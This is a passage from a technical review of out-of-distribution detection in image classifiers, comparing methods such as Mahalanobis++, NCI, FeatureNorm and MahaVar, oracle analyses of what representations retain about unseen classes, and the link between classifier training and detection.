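They squared this difference and averaged it over all directions and classes. The average was 0.26 for SwinV2-B, so a class's variance typically differed from the shared variance by about half (√0.26 = 0.51). For the augreg vision transformer, whose vectors have fairly uniform lengths, the average was 0.05, a typical difference of 22%.

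A small example shows how differences in length can cause both problems. Suppose class A's vectors are about 10 long and class B's about 30, and the sideways spread in each class is a tenth of the length. The standard deviations are then 1 and 3, and the shared variance is (1 + 9)/2 = 5. An unseen image has a vector of length 10 that lies 3 units to the side of class A. That is three standard deviations for class A, but the squared Mahalanobis distance in that direction is only 9/5 = 1.8. Class B's own images also score 1.8 on average, so a threshold loose enough to accept class B also accepts the unseen image.

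Müller and Hein found this kind of error in SwinV2-B. Images with short vectors tended to have small Mahalanobis distances whether or not they came from known classes, and many NINCO images had short vectors. They multiplied the vectors of all the NINCO images by a constant and left the vectors of images from known classes unchanged. The detector caught every NINCO image when the constant was 2 and accepted them all as known when it was 0.5. It still accepted them all when the constant was 0, which put every NINCO vector at the origin.

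### Dividing by length first

The remedy that Müller and Hein propose, Mahalanobis++, adds one step to the ordinary method:

ẑ = z / ‖z‖.

The detector computes the class means and the covariance matrix from the scaled training vectors, and it scales each new vector the same way before scoring it. In the example above, both classes then have a sideways standard deviation of about 0.1. The unseen image is 0.3 to the side, so its squared distance in that direction is about 9, compared with an average of 1 for images from either known class.

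Scaling brought the vectors of SwinV2-B closer to a Gaussian and reduced the variance measure from 0.26 to 0.12. It also spread the detector's mistakes more evenly across classes. With the threshold set to accept 95% of known test images, the ordinary method rejected images from 634 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and Mahalanobis++ rejected images from 728. If every class had the same rejection rate, the number would be around 900, so rejection rates still differ between classes after scaling.

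Müller and Hein tested the method on 44 public ImageNet models. Scaling reduced FPR95 from 42.5% to 34.9%, averaged over the models and five unseen datasets. It improved detection for 41 of the 44 models, and Mahalanobis++ was the best method they compared for 30 of them. The table gives FPR95 on NINCO for some of these models.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|---|
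| SwinV2-B | 87.1% | 58.2% | 31.3% |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | 88.2% | 34.6% | 18.4% |
| ViT-B/16, augreg | 84.5% | 31.3% | 35.7% |
| ViT-B/16, augreg2 | 85.1% | 69.8% | 45.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 80.9% | 69.9% | 61.0% |
| ResNet-50, supervised contrastive | 78.7% | 98.3% | 59.6% |
| Average of 44 models | 84.4% | 53.8% | 42.9% |

The 18.4% FPR95 for ConvNeXtV2-L, a convolutional network, was the lowest on NINCO for any combination of method and model. The two ViT-B/16 models, described earlier, differ only in the final stage of training. Before scaling, the slightly more accurate one accepted more than twice as many unseen images, so accuracy on known classes does not reliably predict whether the raw distance will work.

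Scaling also helps a detector reject noise and other very simple synthetic images, which tend to give short vectors that the raw distance is prone to accept. Müller and Hein tested 17 sets of such images and counted a failure whenever a detector accepted at least 10% of a set. The raw distance failed on 5 sets with a ConvNeXtV2 model, 10 with a SwinV2 model and 14 with a vision transformer pretrained on images and captions. After scaling, it passed on every set with all three models.

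The average gain was similar on CIFAR-100, where Müller and Hein found that scaling reduced FPR95 from 52.5% to 44.1% over eight models.

### Adding length to an angle

Liu and Qin use length as evidence instead of removing it. Their detector, NCI, starts with the angle between the vector and the final-layer weights w_c of the predicted class. It measures this angle from the average training vector μ_G, because under neural collapse the known classes line up with their weights only after subtraction of that average:

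pScore(z) = cos(w_c, z − μ_G) · ‖w_c‖.

A high score means that the image looks familiar. For a given predicted class, accepting every score above a threshold amounts to accepting every vector inside a cone around w_c. The factor ‖w_c‖ makes the cone wider for classes with larger weights. The full score adds the L1 norm:

NCI(z) = pScore(z) + α‖z‖₁.

On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, using the L1 norm did not change average AUROC. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, it raised average AUROC from 0.844 to about 0.89 and reduced FPR95 from 45.6% to 39.3%. FPR95 on iNaturalist fell from 24.1% to 14.3%, but on OpenImage-O it stayed at 31%. Liu and Qin attribute the difference between the two networks to how tightly their known classes cluster. The ImageNet network's clusters are looser, so the angle is less informative and length can add more.

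Measuring the angle from the average may also explain why length added nothing on CIFAR-10, because an angle measured this way already reflects some of the difference in length. In the earlier two-feature example, an angle measured from the origin cannot detect image D, which lies in the same direction as class 1. Measured from the average at (2, 2), the cosine between D and the weights of class 1 is −0.45, compared with 0.71 for the known image A.

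The type of norm matters. Liu and Qin also tried Euclidean length on the ImageNet ResNet-50, which raised AUROC on SSB-hard from 0.668 to 0.691, while the L1 norm raised it to 0.739. Using the largest single feature value as the norm had no effect. The L1 norm was the best of the three on all five datasets.

NCI had the highest average over the two benchmarks, although it was not the best method on either. Nearest-neighbour distance scored higher on CIFAR-10 (0.922) and a method called SCALE scored higher on ImageNet (0.903), but the methods that were strongest on one benchmark tended to be weaker on the other. NCI is also fast, taking 0.54 milliseconds to score a CIFAR-10 image, compared with 0.53 for the maximum softmax probability and 1.95 for nearest-neighbour distance.

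Liu and Qin's method for choosing α is less convincing. They try four values and keep the one that works best on images of random noise, so they don't need real unseen classes. However, noise gives short vectors in most of the models Müller and Hein examined, including models in which natural images from unseen classes give long ones. In such a model, tuning on noise could favour a large weight on length, and the detector would then rate real unseen classes as more familiar.

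### Using the norm of an earlier block

Yu and colleagues use length alone, but measure it wherever in the network it seems most informative. If a block has M features and zₘ(p) is the value of feature m at position p, their score is

FeatureNorm = (1/M) Σₘ √(Σₚ max(zₘ(p), 0)²).

A low value suggests an unseen class. To choose the block, they compare each training image x with its scrambled copy x̂, made as described earlier. They compute

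NormRatio = average of FeatureNorm(x) / FeatureNorm(x̂)

for every block and keep the one with the highest ratio. This procedure needs only known-class images, and it picked the same block in all five training runs of each CIFAR-10 architecture.

On CIFAR-10, the method had an average FPR95 of 13.5% with WideResNet-28, a deeper and wider relative of ResNet-18, while the best competing method had 28.7%. On ImageNet, it had 27.6% with VGG16, about half that of the best competitor, but with ResNet-50 it did worse than ReAct, at 35.5% compared with 31.4%. It also did worse than the energy score on photographs of places, which resemble the training images in visual complexity. With a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, it accepted 62.5% of them, compared with 43.7% for the energy score. The unseen images all came from other datasets, so the averages are weak evidence of how well the method detects unseen classes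 that closely resemble the training classes.

Yu and colleagues blame part of the weakness on the order of operations in standard ResNet blocks, where batch normalisation comes just after each convolution. When they moved it before the convolution in ResNet-18, FPR95 on the photographs of places fell to 49.3%.

The norm of a well-chosen block can also improve other scores. Each logit is proportional to the length of z, so Yu and colleagues replaced that length with the norm of the selected block and left the angles unchanged. With ResNet-18, this reduced the energy score's average FPR95 from 29.7% to 17.6%, so the last layer's length was evidently making detection worse even though its angles were informative.

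### When to keep the length

Differences in length among the known classes distort the covariance matrix. Dividing each vector by its length removes this distortion, but it also removes any difference in length between known and unseen classes. A detector can still use length as evidence by computing distances on the scaled vectors and then adding the original length as a separate term.

Liu and Qin added the L1 norm to the nearest-neighbour distance of Sun and colleagues, which uses scaled vectors, and tested the combination on the ImageNet ResNet-50. AUROC rose on all five unseen datasets, including from 0.864 to 0.928 on iNaturalist and from 0.796 to 0.818 on NINCO.

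A separate term for length also lets the designer choose whether long or short vectors count as evidence of novelty. In models where the raw Mahalanobis distance grows with vector length, long vectors look novel and short ones look familiar. This is backwards if unseen classes give short vectors, as many NINCO images do in SwinV2-B. Scaling then helps because it removes the misleading effect of length, even though length would have been a useful cue if interpreted correctly.

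Where unseen classes give long vectors, their length correctly increases the raw distance, and scaling can make detection worse. This may have happened with the ResNet-50 that Müller and Hein tested. On the three datasets least like ImageNet, scaling raised its FPR95 from 32.2% to 43.0%. On the same datasets, the energy score accepted 96.5% of unseen images, which suggests that these images had large logits and perhaps long vectors.

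Scores that treat long vectors as familiar fail in such networks. *MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) compared detectors on a ResNet-50 and two vision transformers, Swin-B and ViT-B. Two of them, ASH and SCALE, enlarge the features by an amount that depends on the image and then compute the energy, so they are sensitive to length. They were the best methods on the ResNet-50, but on Swin-B the average AUROC was 0.636 for SCALE and 0.232 for ASH, so ASH ranked an unseen image as more familiar than a known one in about three pairs out of four. Length may not be the only cause, since ASH also sets small features to zero.

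Kim and Yoon also reran NCI. Adding the L1 norm raised its average AUROC across the three ImageNet networks from 0.839 to 0.852, and again made no difference on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. This supports the original finding, although the gain is smaller than on the ResNet-50 alone.

### Comparing distances to all the classes

Mahalanobis++ uses only the distance to the nearest class mean. Kim and Yoon noticed that the other distances are informative too. An image from a known class is usually close to one class mean and far from all the others, while an image from an unseen class tends to be at a more even distance from all of them. Their detector, MahaVar, therefore adds the variance of the distances across the classes:

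MahaVar(z) = −min_c d_c(ẑ) + α · Var_c[d_c(ẑ)],

where d_c is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the mean of class c. A high score suggests a known class.

Neural collapse explains why the variance should be high for known classes. Suppose that there are C classes, that every pair of class means is a distance K apart, and that an image lies exactly on the mean of its own class. Using ordinary squared distances for simplicity, one distance is 0 and the other C − 1 are all K². Their variance is

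(C − 1)K⁴ / C².

With ten classes and K² = 2, this is 0.36, while an image equally far from all ten means has a variance of zero. Kim and Yoon prove that the variance of known images stays close to the first value if they lie close enough to their class means. They also prove that known images have a higher variance than any unseen image that is not too closely aligned with a class mean. As with the other arguments from neural collapse, training does not guarantee that unseen images meet this condition.

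Averaged over the three ImageNet networks, AUROC was 0.802 for the raw Mahalanobis distance, 0.878 for Mahalanobis++ and 0.886 for MahaVar. FPR95 was 62.9%, 47.4% and 44.7%, respectively. AUROC rose from 0.828 with Mahalanobis++ to 0.838 with MahaVar on CIFAR-100, and from 0.908 to 0.911 on CIFAR-10, where nearest-neighbour distance did slightly better (0.918). Scaling therefore accounts for most of the improvement over the raw distance, and the variance adds about 0.01 or less to AUROC. Used alone, the variance had an AUROC of only 0.599 on ImageNet.

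The variance helps more if the vectors still have their original lengths. Adding it to the raw distance raised AUROC on ImageNet from 0.802 to 0.868. The algebra suggests a reason. Expanding the squared distance gives

d_c = zᵀS⁻¹z − 2zᵀS⁻¹μ_c + μ_cᵀS⁻¹μ_c.

The first term is the same for every class, so it does not affect the variance. If the last term is also roughly equal across classes, the variance depends only on the middle one, and halving the length of z cuts the variance to a quarter. This makes short vectors look more novel, which offsets the raw distance's tendency to accept them.

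The extra term needs tuning. The best α ranged from 0.05 to 0.1 across the three networks, and raising it to 0.2 on the ResNet-50 reduced validation AUROC from 0.928 to 0.893. Kim and Yoon chose α using validation images from OpenImage-O, which also supplied one of the five test datasets. A designer who has only known-class images could not tune α this way. Kim and Yoon also describe a ratio-based version that has no α and did about as well on the ResNet-50.

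### Checks on known-class data

Scaling is a sensible default for the Mahalanobis distance. Across the 44 models that Müller and Hein tested, it raised average FPR95 by at most about 3 percentage points and lowered it by more than 15 for several models. Held-out images of known classes can help identify the models that scaling makes worse before any unseen class appears.

1. **Compare real and simulated lengths.** Draw random vectors from the fitted Gaussians and compare their lengths with those of real known images. If the real lengths vary much more, scale the vectors.
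2. **Plot length against the Mahalanobis distance.** If known images with longer vectors have systematically larger distances, the detector is partly measuring length. The augreg transformer showed no such pattern, and scaling did not improve it.
3. **Measure how much the class variances differ, before and after scaling.** Müller and Hein report this for 11 models. In ten of them, scaling reduced both the differences and FPR95 on NINCO. In the augreg transformer, it left the differences at 0.05 and raised FPR95.
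4. **Score a vector of zeros with the raw detector.** If the detector accepts it, very short vectors will pass as known whatever the image shows.

The third check is better at predicting whether scaling will help than at predicting how good the detector will be. Before scaling, the class variances differed more in one ConvNeXtV2 model (0.23) than in an older ConvNeXt (0.17), yet the newer model had a lower FPR95 on NINCO (30.3% versus 48.7%).

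None of these checks can show whether to add length as a separate term, because that depends on where unseen classes lie. Scrambled training images are a better substitute for unseen classes than noise, since they keep the colours and textures of real photographs. But they contain no intact objects, so they cannot stand in for a new species that shares most of its parts with a known one. A more realistic test is to retrain the network without a few of the known classes, then compare the vector lengths of images from those classes with those of new images from the remaining ones. This requires at least one extra training run, and the retrained network may not behave exactly like the one in use.

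## How much does the representation retain about unseen classes?

A detector can miss an unseen class either because the network discarded whatever distinguishes that class from the known ones, or because that information is still in z but the score doesn't use it. A better score is enough to fix the second problem, but the first requires a different network. An ordinary AUROC doesn't show which problem is present.

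### The oracle method

Garrepalli separated them with an oracle detector, which breaks the usual rule by learning from labelled examples of the unseen classes. The method has four steps:

1. Train a ResNet-34 on 60% of the images from the known classes.
2. Freeze it and compute z for another 20% of those images and an equal number of images from unseen classes.
3. Train a random forest, which combines the predictions of 1,000 decision trees, to tell the two groups apart using only z.
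4. Test the forest on the remaining 20% of the known-class images and an equal number of new images from the same unseen classes.

Garrepalli trained a second network on the known and unseen classes together and fitted the same kind of forest to its vectors. This shows how well the architecture could do when trained on every class. The table gives AUROC for networks trained with the ordinary softmax loss. Each value is an average over five choices of known classes, except in the last column.

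| Dataset | Maximum logit | Oracle on the same vectors | Oracle on a network trained on all classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (6 known, 4 unseen) | 0.776 | 0.905 | 0.987 |
| CIFAR-100 (80 known, 20 unseen) | 0.717 | 0.789 | 0.809 |

On CIFAR-10, the maximum logit scores 0.129 lower than the forest does on the same vectors. Training the network on all the classes adds another 0.082 to the forest's score, so the original vectors had lost some information about the unseen classes. However, more of the gap comes from information that the vectors retain but the maximum logit doesn't use.

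On CIFAR-100, by contrast, most of the difficulty has little to do with the classes being unseen. The score accounts for 0.072 of the shortfall and the representation for 0.020, but the other 0.191 remains even when the network has trained on every class. These networks classified only about 56% of CIFAR-100 images correctly, so they often confused the classes even when trained with labels. Garrepalli also suggests that an unseen class is more likely to share features with some known class when there are 80 known classes.

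Garrepalli describes the second network as trained on all of the data, including the test images. If so, the values in the last column would be too high. The CIFAR-100 result suggests that the network did not train on the test images, because a ResNet-34 that had would probably have memorised them and scored close to 1.

### What an oracle result proves

A high oracle AUROC proves that z contains enough information to separate these known classes from these unseen ones. A low AUROC is much weaker evidence that the information is missing, because a different oracle might separate the classes using the same vectors.

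Garrepalli's results show how much it matters what the forest is trained to distinguish. One of the CIFAR-10 networks learned a separate yes-or-no decision for each class instead of a softmax. On that network, the maximum logit reached 0.767, and a forest that learned only "known" and "unseen" reached 0.895. A forest that learned each known class separately, with the unseen classes as one extra category, reached 0.786. That result alone would have suggested that the maximum logit already extracted nearly all the information about unseen classes. On CIFAR-100, the forest with separate classes did slightly better than the two-way forest, scoring 0.803 against 0.789 on the softmax network.

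Li and colleagues use a simpler oracle, a linear classifier, on networks trained on ImageNet. They say that no score based on the features can close the gap between its AUROC and 1. That claim is too strong, because a linear classifier can miss differences that other scores detect. Suppose four known classes form round clouds with a standard deviation of 1 around (4, 0), (0, 4), (−4, 0) and (0, −4), and an unseen class forms a similar cloud around the origin. A linear oracle can do no better than chance, since the known classes lie evenly on every side. The feature norm, which needs no labels, has an AUROC of 0.99. Dietterich notes that linear models cannot easily access the extra information in Garrepalli's networks.

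An oracle's results can also overstate what a practical detector could achieve. A forest trained on ships and frogs learns where they fall in the representation, which may not help with horses. Garrepalli tested each forest on new images of the unseen classes it had trained on, not on other unseen classes, so Dietterich warns that the information may not describe the space outside the known classes in general. The gap of 0.129 on CIFAR-10 therefore leaves room for improvement in principle, but a detector fitted only to known classes may be unable to close much of it.

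### Do these detectors answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues argue that better scores cannot solve the underlying problem, which is that detectors don't directly measure whether an image belongs to a class outside the training set. A distance-based detector measures whether the image's vector is unusual, and a logit-based one measures whether the network's output is ambiguous among the known classes. Either measurement matches what the user wants to know only if training happened to produce features that set the new class apart.

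Detection can fail when the representation retains too little about an unseen class. In their test with dogs, described earlier, the Mahalanobis distance barely beat guessing, even though the network classified 95% of images from its three known classes correctly. Confidence can fail in the same way. A small network they trained on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks about as confidently as it classified real trucks.

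Logit-based detectors can also reject known images for the wrong reason. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so more than one label is correct and the network's confidence is appropriately low. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find these photographs, then tried to distinguish them from ImageNet-OOD, a set of unseen classes from the larger ImageNet-21K collection, but the AUROC was only about 0.6. Conversely, networks were so confident about pictures of striped textures that every logit-based score did little better than guessing. Across 14 models and three unseen datasets, the maximum softmax probability averaged an FPR95 of 66.5%.

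Other results are much better, including those of Tan and colleagues on Panamanian moths and of Mahalanobis++ on NINCO with its best network. They are consistent with the argument, which implies that detection should work when the known classes require features that also describe the new one. Distinguishing a thousand known classes requires many more features than distinguishing three. Li and colleagues themselves recommend pre-training on many classes.

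They add that some successes are less impressive than they look, because several of the best ImageNet models had first trained on ImageNet-21K, which contains the supposedly unseen classes of ImageNet-OOD. These models had a much higher AUROC than others with similar ImageNet accuracy. But even with the largest model they tested, a version of DINOv2 trained on a huge collection of unlabelled images, their linear oracle had an error of more than 5% on ImageNet-OOD.

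Li and colleagues conclude that using supervised classifiers this way is fundamentally flawed. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that success on one set of unseen classes guarantees nothing about the next. An answer to a different question can still be useful if it usually agrees with the answer to the right one. The alternative they favour also has a difficulty. They would like to estimate the probability that an image x is out-of-distribution, which Bayes' rule makes proportional to

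p(x | OOD) / p(x).

The numerator describes what unseen images look like, so estimating it would require an assumption about them, just as the existing scores do.

### Irrelevant directions

Mahalanobis distance can fail to detect an unseen class even when z contains the information that distinguishes it. Suppose that an unseen class differs from the nearest known class by four standard deviations in one direction and not at all in the others. If z has 10 independent features, the squared Mahalanobis distance to the known class averages 10 for images of that class and 26 for images of the unseen class, and AUROC is about 0.95. With 1,024 features, the averages are 1,024 and 1,040. The difference is still 16, but AUROC falls to about 0.60 because the random variation from the other 1,023 directions is much larger than this difference.

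Li and colleagues measured how much this matters by using the unseen data to choose directions. They computed the main directions of variation in the known and unseen vectors together, and kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever gave the Mahalanobis distance its highest AUROC. On four ImageNet networks, this raised AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two vision transformers among them, it nearly closed the gap between the Mahalanobis distance and the linear oracle.

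A designer who has only known-class images cannot choose which directions to use. In one vision transformer, the 32 directions that helped detect ImageNet-OOD made detection worse for textures and iNaturalist. The relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM are designed to pick out informative directions using only known data, but for the vision transformers they gave little or no improvement over the plain Mahalanobis distance on ImageNet-OOD.

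A more accurate description of the known classes does not necessarily make unseen classes easier to detect. Li and colleagues fitted Gaussians to a ResNet-50's vectors, then gradually replaced their covariance matrix with the identity matrix. The Gaussians described ImageNet images less and less accurately, yet AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose steadily. One likely reason is that the fitted covariance magnifies differences along directions in which known vectors hardly vary, which only amplifies noise if the unseen classes do not differ from the known ones in those directions.

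### Adding a reconstruction objective

If classification gives a network no reason to keep information about unseen classes, a second task might. Garrepalli attached a decoder, a network that tries to rebuild the image from z, and trained both together to minimise

loss = cross-entropy + λ × reconstruction error,

where the error is the squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels. To rebuild an image, z has to hold details that classification could ignore.

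The representation did retain more about unseen classes. The two-way oracle rose from 0.905 to 0.983 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.789 to 0.825 on CIFAR-100. But the maximum logit rose only from 0.776 to 0.787 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.717 to 0.724 on CIFAR-100, gains small enough to be due to chance. The local outlier factor did not improve on CIFAR-10. The detectors that needed no examples of unseen classes could therefore use almost none of the extra information. The irrelevant directions described above may explain this, since rebuilding an image means recording its background and lighting as well as the object.

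Dietterich adds that the experiment used labelled test data to set λ, which was 0.9 for CIFAR-10 and 0.005 for CIFAR-100. The improvement may be smaller for a designer who has to choose λ without examples from the unseen classes.

An autoencoder trained only to reconstruct images did much worse. It can detect novelty by its reconstruction error, which should be larger for unfamiliar images. This gave an AUROC of up to 0.98 on handwritten digits, but at most 0.61 on CIFAR-10. Garrepalli suspects that pixel-by-pixel error misses what matters about a photograph's content, and suggests that complex backgrounds are one reason such networks are hard to train.

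### Reading earlier layers

Information missing from z may survive in an earlier layer. Guglielmo and Masana (2025), in *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, computed the energy score from the outputs of every layer of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and used an oracle to pick the best layer for each unseen dataset. Compared with the energy of the logits, this raised average AUROC from 0.876 to 0.903 for near novelty (CIFAR-100 and a small version of ImageNet) and from 0.912 to 0.960 for far novelty, such as digits and textures.

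The oracle chose both the layer and whether high or low energy meant novelty, which a real detector could not do. The second choice was needed because some of the best layers gave unseen images lower energy than known ones. The best layers for detecting new classes tended to be late in the network, while early layers did well at detecting blurred or noisy versions of known classes.

Without the oracle, the advantage disappeared. Guglielmo and Masana combined the energies of all the layers into one vector and fitted three ordinary detectors to it. The best detector, based on nearest neighbours, had an AUROC of 0.851 for near novelty and 0.890 for far novelty, both lower than the AUROCs obtained from the energy of the logits alone. The useful layer, like the useful direction, depends on a novelty that nobody has seen yet.

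Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025), in *Mysteries of the Deep*, compared layers in a wider range of networks and found that the last layer was usually the best single choice. Averaging scores over several layers barely changed the results for vision transformers trained with class labels. It helped more with CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. CLIP can detect novelty by comparing an image with the names of the known classes. The comparison of layers may understate what earlier layers contain, because it fed their outputs to a final stage trained only on the last layer's outputs.

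Meza De la Jara and colleagues chose layers for CLIP without using unseen examples. They tried many combinations on unlabelled known images and kept the one whose scores were most concentrated, as measured by the entropy of their histogram. With ImageNet as the known data, FPR95 fell from 42.3% to 30.7% on average for one version of CLIP. It fell from 57.3% to 25.5% on textures, but rose from 37.4% to 45.6% on SUN, a set of scene photographs.

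A simpler approach is to fix the layers in advance. *Prototype Fusion* (Gul, Elmahallawy and colleagues, 2026) uses the last three stages of a network. At each stage, it averages every feature over the positions in the image, scales the result to length 1, and takes its cosine similarity to the nearest class mean. The score is the average of the three similarities. In the paper's tests, this beat using only the last stage, and weighting the stages equally worked better than favouring any one of them.

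The gains come mostly from far novelty. The table compares AUROC for their method and for the maximum softmax probability.

| Network and known classes | Unseen images | Softmax probability | Three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | House numbers (far) | 0.936 | 0.989 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 (near) | 0.888 | 0.879 |
| DenseNet-100, CIFAR-100 | House numbers (far) | 0.798 | 0.963 |
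| DenseNet-100, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 (near) | 0.757 | 0.676 |

The simple textures that a network's earlier stages pick up differ greatly between house numbers and photographs of animals. They differ much less between two sets of small photographs, where including the earlier stages in an average can dilute the more useful evidence from the last stage.

Gul and colleagues also report gains on ImageNet, but some of the competing methods scored implausibly low. ReAct had an average AUROC of 0.266 on their ResNet-50, which is far worse than guessing. On another network it had 0.929 and beat their method. The ResNet-50 may represent unseen images unusually, as one of Müller and Hein's networks seems to, or the experiment may have been set up incorrectly.

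### Features that the last layer suppresses

Some information reaches z and is lost in the final step, because a feature with a weight near zero hardly affects the logit. In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) propose that these small weights help the classifier but hurt the detector, which they call the attenuation hypothesis. For example, a feature that matters for zebras should not affect the logit for buses, but if an image classified as a bus activates that feature strongly, the classification may be wrong.

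ViM uses evidence from directions that have little effect on the logits as a whole. Rabinowitz and colleagues examine features that have little weight for the predicted class, even if they matter for other classes. In the networks they analysed, every feature had a large weight for at least one class and a small weight for others.

Their score combines the features before and after weighting. Let m be the predicted class and let z ⊙ w_m be the list of products that add up to its logit, apart from any constant. They join the two lists into one vector,

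C(x) = (z, z ⊙ w_m),

and compute its cosine similarity to the average of the same vector over correctly classified training images of class m. They rescale the similarity to lie between 0 and 1 and multiply it by the maximum logit, which they also rescale to that range.

In the earlier two-feature example, class 1 has weights (1, 0) and its mean is (4, 0). An unseen image at (4, 3) has the same class 1 logit as the mean, 4, and the same weighted products, (4, 0). The extra activation of 3 appears only in z. The image's joined vector is (4, 3, 4, 0) and the class 1 average is (4, 0, 4, 0), so their cosine similarity is 0.88.

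Rabinowitz and colleagues tested the method on five ImageNet networks, using a measure that counts a known image as correct only if the detector accepts it and the classifier names the right class. On NINCO with a ResNet-50, the method's area under the resulting curve was 0.699, compared with 0.664 for the maximum softmax probability and 0.625 for the maximum logit. With Hiera-H, a large vision transformer, the figures were 0.812, 0.760 and 0.706.

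The evidence that the method works is stronger than the evidence for its explanation. On the ResNet-50, similarity computed from z alone scored 0.681 and from the weighted products alone 0.365, which fits the idea that weighting removes useful information. On Hiera-H, however, the two scored 0.809 and 0.807. If small weights had removed the useful information, the weighted products should have scored clearly lower. Summing the products into a single logit may lose more information than the weighting does, because many different patterns of features add up to the same total. Combining z with the weighted products added at most 0.009 to the better of the two scores on the three networks in this comparison.

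### What known features leave unexplained

The familiarity hypothesis implies that a detector will miss a novel object with plenty of familiar features. Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023), in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, try to catch such objects by measuring how much of the input the network leaves unexplained. They use B-cos networks, whose whole computation for a given input x reduces to multiplying x by a set of weights w(x) that depends on x. Training encourages these weights to line up with the parts of the input that the network uses. The novelty score is

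G(x) = 1 − cos(w(x), x),

which is large when the weights and the input point in different directions. They add this to an ordinary familiarity score, the sum of the distances from the image's vector to its two nearest training vectors.

One test of the method used a single known class at a time, with a separate network fine-tuned for each class to distinguish its images from artificial outliers. AUROC averaged 0.953 over eight datasets, compared with 0.938 for the best competing method. The hardest test of new object types paired each CIFAR-10 class with the CIFAR-100 class most easily confused with it. Adding the novelty score raised performance from 0.78 to 0.91 when the known class was dogs and the unseen class was wolves, but performance stayed at 0.83 when the known class was trucks and the unseen class was pickup trucks.

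Sivaprasad and Fritz can compute the novelty score from the pixels or from any layer. For defects such as scratches on manufactured parts, they use the pixels, so the score can reflect details that later layers discard. For new classes that closely resemble the known one, they compare the features just before the last layer with what that layer explains. This score uses information that z already contains, so it cannot recover anything lost earlier. They report about 40% fewer misclassified images, but they chose each threshold using the test labels, so a deployed detector might gain less.

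### Classifiers trained in a single domain

The loss of information may be worst when all the training images look alike. In *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026), Yang, Kar and colleagues study classifiers trained in a single domain, such as microscope slides, satellite images or photographs of food. They argue that the general appearance shared by every class does not help to tell the classes apart, so training creates no pressure to preserve it.

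A simple linear model shows how training can remove the information that distinguishes a new image from a known one. Suppose an image is x = ya + s, where the label y is 1 or −1, a is a fixed vector, and s is variation unrelated to the label. The representation is z = Ax. Training minimises the classification error plus a penalty on the size of A and of the final weights. Any part of A that responds to directions perpendicular to a adds to the penalty without reducing the error, so training removes it. If an image from another domain differs from a known image by a vector δ perpendicular to a, then Aδ = 0 and both images have the same representation.

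*Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) uses information theory to make a similar argument. It proves that, under its assumptions, z retains no information about the domain, and gives an example in which FPR95 for handwritten digits was 53%.

Real networks come close to this but do not lose everything. Yang and colleagues measured the effective rank of the representation, which is roughly the number of directions in which it varies:

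r = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of the total variance along the i-th main direction. If the variance is spread evenly over seven directions, r is 7. They trained ResNet-50 networks, whose representations have 2,048 features, on eight datasets. In six of them, the effective rank was between 0.86 and 1.15 times the number of known classes. The exceptions were photographs of rocks and of rubbish, which vary a great deal within each class. Even in the six collapsed datasets, unseen images usually had larger components outside the main class directions than known images did, so some evidence of novelty remained.

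To preserve more information about unseen classes, Yang and colleagues use a frozen DINOv2 model as a teacher. They remove the directions that separate the known classes from its features, then train the classifier to predict both the class and the remaining features. The teacher is not needed after training. The table shows results for the Mahalanobis distance, averaged over the eight datasets. Yang and colleagues define FPR95 differently from the rest of this literature, as the share of known images rejected when the threshold catches 95% of unseen ones.

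| Representation | Unseen images from other domains | Unseen classes from the same domain |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 25.6% | 70.1% |
| ResNet-50, trained with the teacher | 13.9% | 59.1% |
| Teacher alone | 1.1% | 81.2% |

The teacher detects images from another domain almost perfectly, but it is worse than either classifier at detecting a new class within the same domain. Its features capture the general appearance of tissue slides, while the features of a classifier trained on tissue types depend more on the differences between those types. Combining the teacher with a classifier helps with both kinds of novelty, but Yang and colleagues still regard detecting new classes within the same domain as a largely unsolved problem. Stream insects photographed in one laboratory apparatus would be single-domain data, so an unknown species among them would be the harder kind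 of novelty to detect.

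## How does the classifier's training change what it can detect?

Two networks with the same architecture and known classes can retain different information about unseen classes, depending on how they were trained. In practice, more accurate classifiers usually detect unseen classes better, but only up to a point. Under the six-bit argument, better training should instead make detection worse, because a classifier that specialises more fully in its known classes should retain less information about anything else.

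### Accuracy on known classes

Vaze and colleagues trained VGG32 on sets of digits, house numbers and small photographs, holding back some classes from each. They used ordinary training with the maximum softmax probability, and two versions of a specialised method called ARPL. Across these experiments, accuracy on the known classes had a correlation of 0.95 with AUROC for detecting the unseen ones. Differences between the datasets probably explain some of this correlation. Handwritten digits are easy to classify, and unseen digits are easy to detect, while TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, is hard in both respects. Pooling the two would produce a correlation even if improving a classifier did not improve detection.

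Their ImageNet experiment avoids this problem because all the networks have the same 1,000 known classes. Across several architectures, the correlation was 0.88 for SSB-hard, the set of unseen classes that resemble ImageNet's, and 0.63 for an easier set. Within the ResNet family it was 0.99 and 1.00, but those networks differ mainly in size, so the result is only weak evidence about the effect of training one network in different ways.

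Vaze and colleagues also improved the training by running it for longer, altering the training images in more varied ways, and using label smoothing, which sets the target probability for the correct class slightly below 100%. On TinyImageNet, the AUROC of the maximum softmax probability rose from a previously published 0.577 to 0.827. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 0.677 to 0.901, and switching to the maximum logit raised the AUROC to 0.936. When they trained the stronger version of ARPL with the same improvements, its average AUROC was within 0.001 of the maximum logit's. Some of the apparent progress of specialised methods may therefore have come from better training in general.

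### The calibration argument

To explain the link, Vaze and colleagues turn to calibration. A classifier is perfectly calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the labels it assigns with 80% confidence are correct. If ŷ is the predicted class, y the true class and c the confidence, this means

P(ŷ = y | c = p) = p for every p from 0 to 1.

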